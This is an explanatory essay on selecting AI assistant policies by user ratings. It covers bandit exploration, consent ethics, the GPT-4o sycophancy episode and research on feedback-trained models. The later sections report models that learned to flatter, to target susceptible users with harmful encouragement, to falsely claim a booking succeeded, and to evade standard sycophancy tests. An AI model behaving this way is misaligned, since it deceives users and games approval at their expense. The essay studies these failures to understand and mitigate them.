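A service with many users can learn about each one separately or pool their ratings. Suppose it chooses among five policies, A, B, C, G and H, which please users 60, 70, 50, 65 and 20 percent of the time on average. A million users send 100 requests each. Five percent of them have difficulty reading. H pleases these users 90 percent of the time, while every other policy pleases them 30 percent of the time.

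A separate UCB1 for each user runs all five policies at least once, so all 950,000 people who dislike H receive it. A pooled UCB1 keeps one record for all users. The figures below are rough estimates from the UCB1 formula, and losses are relative to the best policy for each user.

| | Separate UCB1 for each user | One pooled UCB1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of H on people who dislike it | 7 million | 140 |
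| Thumbs-up lost per user, majority | 11 | Almost 0 |
| Thumbs-up lost per user, people who read with difficulty | 22 | 60 |
| Total thumbs-up lost | 12 million | 3 million |

The difference arises because UCB1's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. A million separate learners with 100 trials each therefore accumulate far more total regret than one learner that pools all 100 million trials.

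Pooling lowers the total loss, but the minority bears nearly all of it because the system settles on B for everyone. The system tries H only about 150 times, and only seven or eight of those trials are with people who need it. Because it keeps a single average for each policy, it can't detect that those few people were pleased.

Exploration also burdens early users more than later ones. About 60 of the 150 trials of H happen within the first 10,000 requests out of 100 million. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Gafni and Markovetzki, 2025) proposes using the economic notion of envy to measure such differences between users.

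A compromise is to start every user with the pooled winner and explore only if that person seems unhappy. If the system tried H whenever a user's first six replies from B got at most one thumbs-up, it would try H with about 21,000 of the 50,000 people who need it and about 7,400 of the 950,000 who don't. Later checks would find more of the people who need it. If users' requests show signs of reading difficulty, a contextual bandit could do better.

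### Consent and notice

These calculations don't determine whether the system may try H on anyone without asking. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) apply three principles from research ethics to systems that run experiments automatically. Respect for persons protects users' autonomy, beneficence minimizes their risk, and justice requires that the risk be distributed fairly. The principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, written after scandals in American medical research.

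On a strict reading of the first principle, the developer's good intentions don't matter. *Respect for Persons*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, says that participants, not researchers, decide, even if the researcher considers the experiment harmless or beneficial. In the Horizons interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst similarly says that people in a study must be informed about potential risks even when those risks are low. The interview followed an outcry over University of Zurich researchers who had used AI on the discussion site Reddit from November 2024 to March 2025 without users' consent.

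Companies usually face weaker requirements than research institutions, which must review experiments on people and their consent procedures, as *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* points out. The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent* criticizes a five-year experiment on 20 million LinkedIn users who did not know they were part of it.

Consent is also harder to define for a bandit than for a fixed trial. The system chooses policies using ratings that don't exist yet when users consent, so the developer can't tell them in advance which policy they will receive. The developer can describe the range of policies and keep users who decline on a baseline policy, but then the system learns only from those who agree. If people who read with difficulty tend to give up on the consent form, the trial loses the users for whom H would be best.

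A less demanding position is that users should be told about the trial and every policy in the pool should be acceptable. Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* advises companies to tell users about tests and to check all the policies first. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* reports that nearly 40 percent of users value transparency most in social-media experiments, more than choose any other factor. *Bit by Bit* adds that a study can be permissible without consent and that researchers can sometimes ask for consent afterwards, though asking then does little for someone the trial has already insulted.

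### Whether every launch is an experiment

Michelle Meyer and Christopher Chabris object that this debate ignores the alternative to experimenting. In a post for the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), Meyer argues that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing option A on everyone based on intuition. She calls the opposite reaction the "A/B illusion". Collins quotes the two in *Please experiment on us* as saying that companies, lawmakers and doctors already experiment on people whenever they introduce something without knowing its consequences.

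The numbers in the example support them. If the developer picks A by intuition and gives it to all million users, the loss is about 13 million thumbs-up, more than four times the loss with pooled learning. Nobody discovers this loss, because there is nothing to compare A with.

Some evidence suggests that people judge the two cases differently. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, asked people about pairs of policies and about experiments comparing them. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes a scenario where a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety rules. The director can print the rules on badges, print them on posters, or assign patients at random and compare infection rates. People rated the experiment the least appropriate choice in nearly every scenario.

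Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute the original paper's statistics. They reanalysed seven of its nine scenarios with a correction and found no aversion to experiments in any of them. In their own research, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worst option. If they are right, users who object to a trial may only be objecting to H.

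The reply from Meyer and Chabris is strongest when every option is untested. If the assistant already has a baseline policy that users find acceptable, the developer can leave it in place, and exploring adds a risk that users didn't face before. The argument also concerns options that nobody has reason to object to, but most users would object to H. Even when testing a policy is better than launching it on intuition, the developer can usually tell people about the test.

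### Sharing the burden and knowing when to stop

Choosing users at random is not enough to distribute risk fairly, because the same trial can harm one person more than another. A confusing reply is a nuisance to someone planning a holiday but may be serious for someone trying to understand a medical letter. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* points to tests of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, where people can hardly refuse. A developer could run exploratory trials only on requests where a bad answer matters little, but the system would then get no evidence about serious requests. Asking paid, informed raters hypothetical questions is a better way to get that evidence.

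Research codes also require that participants can withdraw at any time and that the experimenter be ready to stop at any time, according to the summary in *QTM 385*, a set of course notes. Ordinary bandit methods don't follow either rule. UCB1, for example, retries every policy indefinitely, so a user who has complained about policy H will eventually get it again.

The developer has to add these rules from outside the algorithm. One rule could remove a policy for everyone if it draws six serious complaints in its first 200 trials. This rule would have a 94 percent chance of stopping a policy that seriously upsets 5 percent of users, and a less than 2 percent chance of stopping one that seriously upsets 1 percent. A policy like H, which offends many people but is best for a few, should not be removed for everyone. Instead, a single clear objection from a user should end its trials for that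 user, even if the UCB index still favours another trial.

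## When the highest-rated policy is not the best one

Complaints won't stop a harmful policy if the people it harms like it. Suppose the assistant's pool now has just two policies, a candid one (A) and a new one that flatters the user (B). Each policy's true value here is the share of its replies that leave the user better off.

| Policy | True value | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, candid | 0.70 | 0.60 |
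| B, flattering | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The system receives only the approvals. If it settles on B, it loses 0.20 of true value per trial compared with A, or 2,000 helpful replies over 10,000 trials. Choosing between the two at random would lose only 1,000.

Experiments with people suggest that policies like B exist. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, people who had used a sycophantic AI were less willing to say they should apologize or change their behaviour, and more likely to say they would use it again.

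### Why a better bandit does more harm

Each trial of A loses 0.05 thumbs-up on average and saves 0.20 in true value. If R is the system's regret in thumbs-up, its loss of true value over T trials is therefore

$$L=0.20\,T-4R.$$

| Share of 10,000 trials given to B | Regret in thumbs-up | Helpful replies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random choice) | 250 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 100 | 1,600 |
| 95% | 25 | 1,900 |
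| 100% | 0 | 2,000 |

For each additional thumbs-up that a better algorithm gains, users get four fewer helpful replies. The regret bounds for UCB1 and Thompson sampling still hold, but they limit only R, and in this case L is large when R is small.

Longer tests have the same effect. A developer who tries each policy 100 times has about a 23 percent chance of seeing A ahead by luck and choosing it. With 1,000 trials of each, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

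### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI first used thumbs ratings in training, where it added a reward signal based on them. This change and others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no test of the same training without the thumbs data.

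User feedback also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the launch checks specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

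*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose among candidate versions of a ChatGPT update. Engineers made many versions, and a handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores went into A/B tests. Users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily, but OpenAI released it anyway.

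The newspaper's account differs from OpenAI's on two points. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had opened a discussion channel about it. OpenAI also described the restored version, GG, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI went back to it to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

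### Training on ratings and selecting by them

Selecting by ratings can favour a flattering policy but, unlike training on ratings, cannot create one. There is evidence that both contributed in the GPT-4o case, but the evidence for selection is more direct. OpenAI stated that it launched the update because users responded well to it. Its account of the training is a diagnosis made afterwards, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that its teams blamed training that gave too much weight to conversations users had liked.

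Neither source gives the results for the other candidates in the A/B test, so we don't know whether OpenAI had a less sycophantic version of similar ability, or how much approval HH gained by flattery. People also made the selection after a single comparison, whereas a bandit would have moved users to HH automatically, without a meeting where the tone team could object.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that Meta developed to increase engagement with its social chat characters. For each release, the developers chose among checkpoints by offline evaluation and then ran a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight models released after launch increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4 percent in engagement depth.

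The developers also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. They used two of these predictors, and only to choose which sample answers to train on. They call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

Engagement alone is a poor measure of true value. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use it more, but a selector that rewards daily return can't distinguish that from heavy use causing harm.

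### Models that learn which users to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users to see what maximizing approval would produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the replies. They then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

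| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Encourage violence, theft or drug use if the user wanted to hear that |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | Agree with the user, however extreme the view |

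In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Background information implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

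Countermeasures only partly helped. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up to 75 percent of the training data. In the booking task, after a second model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to notice.

The study had no real users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a milder effect in models trained to earn "love" reactions from real users. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent with a moderate weight on those reactions and 2.8 percent with a heavy one, because messages like "bye, sending love!" had often earned "love" reactions.

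In a follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model can't tell who wants validation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simulated users whose emotional reactions served as the reward. Between 0 and 50 percent of the users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were at fault in a conflict. The Reddit community had already judged half the posters to be at fault.

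The original model told 34 percent of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, at 34 to 36 percent. The rate rose by about 3 points for every 10-point increase in validation-seekers' share of the training users, or by 4 points according to a second AI judge.

Zhang and colleagues separated the model's ability to tell the two groups of posters apart from its general tendency to side with posters. That ability did not decline, but the tendency grew, so posters who weren't at fault also received more support. Asking for honesty did not measurably limit the increase. In models trained with a quarter or half of the users seeking validation, the rate of support rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to hear if they were wrong, and by 13 for those who didn't ask.

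When users' goals were visible in training, the model targeted people much as in the earlier study. It sided with at least 96 percent of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault. It sided with at-fault posters who did not ask for validation less often than the original model did.

### What carries over to a fixed pool

Both studies changed the models by training them, whereas a selector can't create new ways to mislead users. But the effect of who is visible also applies to a selector, as policies A and B show. Suppose a quarter of users are validation-seekers, who approve of A 30 percent of the time and B 95 percent, while other users approve of A 70 percent of the time and B 55 percent. The average approval rates are then 0.60 for A and 0.65 for B, as in the opening example.

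A pooled bandit can't distinguish seekers from other users, so it runs A for everyone when seekers are less than about 19 percent of users and B for everyone when they are more. When it runs B, it flatters people who would rather have a candid answer, as the model with hidden goals does.

A contextual bandit that can recognize seekers sends them to B even if they are only 2 percent of users. Average approval rises from 0.692 to 0.705. True value falls by an average of 0.004 per trial across all users, but by 0.20 for seekers.

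Targeting is easier to detect in a selector than in a trained model, where it is encoded in the weights. The selector's log records which policy answered each request, so the developer can have someone read the requests that went to B. By contrast, a random sample of 90 replies would contain only about two to seekers.

Filtering a pool of policies can also backfire. If the developer removes every policy that lies about failed bookings but misses one that talks users out of booking, that one may then get the highest ratings.

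### Policies that change what people want

So far each user's wishes have stayed the same, but a policy can also raise its score by changing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the score for an action depend on the person's current state of mind, θ. A system that adds up ratings as they arrive maximizes

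$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t the action and H the number of steps. The person at step t judges step t, even if the system's earlier actions made them into that person.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the first such item and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he scores each further item +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. From the third step on, influencing Bob scores higher than doing nothing, even though Bob as he was at the start would never have wanted any of it.

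This can happen without planning by the selector if a policy that shows conspiracy theories runs long enough for the selector to receive the later scores. RLPA would give such a policy enough time, because it makes runs longer and longer to keep one policy's lingering effects from distorting another's scores.

Discounting old ratings doesn't help, because it treats Bob's new taste as drift that the system should follow. After ten steps, the conspiracy policy's plain average is 80. If each score loses 10 percent of its weight per step, the average is 88, because Bob's only objection is also his oldest rating. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that periodic retraining may not help, because a person whose preferences have changed may express the new ones again.

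Shorter trials prevent some kinds of influence but encourage others. In a second example, clickbait gets a high score at first and then destroys the user's trust, so only a system that plans further ahead will avoid it.

Keeping randomly chosen users on each policy over the same period corrects for changing standards, but it doesn't remove a policy's influence on its users' taste. If policy B's users have come to expect flattery and policy A's have not, B still gets the higher average rating. The developer can measure this influence by showing both groups the same set of flattering and candid replies. If B's users rate the flattering ones higher than A's users do, and the groups were alike at the start, B has probably changed their taste.

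Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics could describe influence that most people would welcome, such as a good teacher's, so it does not show whether the change is bad. They compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. Judging by a person's initial wishes can trap them in those wishes, and judging by their final wishes permits any influence that leaves them satisfied. A stricter rule accepts a policy only if every version of the person prefers it to having no system at all, but in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that rule.

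### Later outcomes, experts and several measures

OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A later rating can reflect consequences that the user couldn't have known about when the reply arrived. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, gave above-average thumbs ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below average when a conversation had actually distorted a user's value judgments or actions, but they were still above average when it had distorted the user's picture of reality, presumably because people who believe something false don't know that it's false.

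Outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion are therefore a better check. A tutor can give a test a month later, and a booking assistant can look up whether the ticket exists. These results arrive too late to guide each choice, but the developer doesn't need many of them. With the test used earlier for approval rates, it takes about 90 outcomes per policy to distinguish true values of 0.70 and 0.50, compared with about 1,470 ratings per policy to distinguish the approval rates of 0.65 and 0.60.

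Experts can also judge a small sample of replies. Some who tested GPT-4o noticed that something was wrong, but nobody had to act on their concerns. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative grounds even when A/B tests look good. For a bandit, reviewers would need the power to remove a policy during the run. They would also need to know what to look for, since most of OpenAI's testers apparently did not identify the problem as sycophancy.

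A developer could instead combine several measures in one score. In the example, A wins if experts' judgments match true value and approval has less than 80 percent of the weight. More measures don't help if they share a bias. OpenAI had thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and daily return, but all three came from users' immediate reactions to the model. General benchmarks may miss the problem too. Zhang and colleagues found that standard tests of sycophancy and empathy hardly detected the change in their main model, but their comparison of at-fault and not-at-fault posters did detect it.

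### Repairing the score from comparisons

Another remedy is to keep the existing score and learn where it goes wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes a method that repeats four steps.

1. The system trains a policy to maximize the current score.
2. People compare that policy's behaviour with the behaviour of a trusted reference policy.
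3. The system learns a correction g and adds it to the original score.
4. It trains a new policy on the corrected score.

The correction stays close to zero wherever the original score ranks the two behaviours as people do. Where the score is wrong, the method tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour rather than raise that of the better one. This suits scores that err by being too high, which the researchers consider the usual case. On benchmarks designed to have misleading scores, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a new score from scratch. The researchers also prove a regret bound of order √T, assuming that the value of a behaviour is linear in known features and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

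With a fixed pool, the developer could skip the training and rerank the policies. If experts comparing A's replies with B's consistently marked down flattery, a correction of −0.10 would lower B's score to 0.55, below A's 0.60.

The result depends on who makes the comparisons. Users who like flattery would also prefer B's replies in a side-by-side comparison, so the method would correct nothing. Experts or users who already know how things turned out are more likely to expose the error.

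### What ratings reveal that designers miss

Replacing users' ratings with experts' judgments is also risky, because the experts may be wrong about what people need. The designers might have thought policy H's very simple explanations were condescending to everyone. Only ratings from people who read with difficulty would show that the policy helped them.

A score learned from past data can also be easier to exploit than users' real reactions. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, gives this as a reason to train directly on user signals. In its A/B test, time spent in the app rose 0.30 percent with real user signals and 0.27 percent with a learned reward model. But new follows rose 2.0 percent with user signals and 7.3 percent with the learned model, so the better method depended on which behaviour the developers wanted.

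In the GPT-4o case, users in the A/B test had liked HH, but many vocal users complained about its flattery as soon as OpenAI released it. Their written complaints revealed a problem that the average ratings had not shown.

User reactions to the safer model that followed are harder to interpret. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating and dealt better with signs of mental illness, and that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. Its designers may have removed warmth that was good for people, or users may have missed validation that had been harming them. Either could explain a low rating, so the developer would have to ask those users what they missed and check how they were doing some months later.
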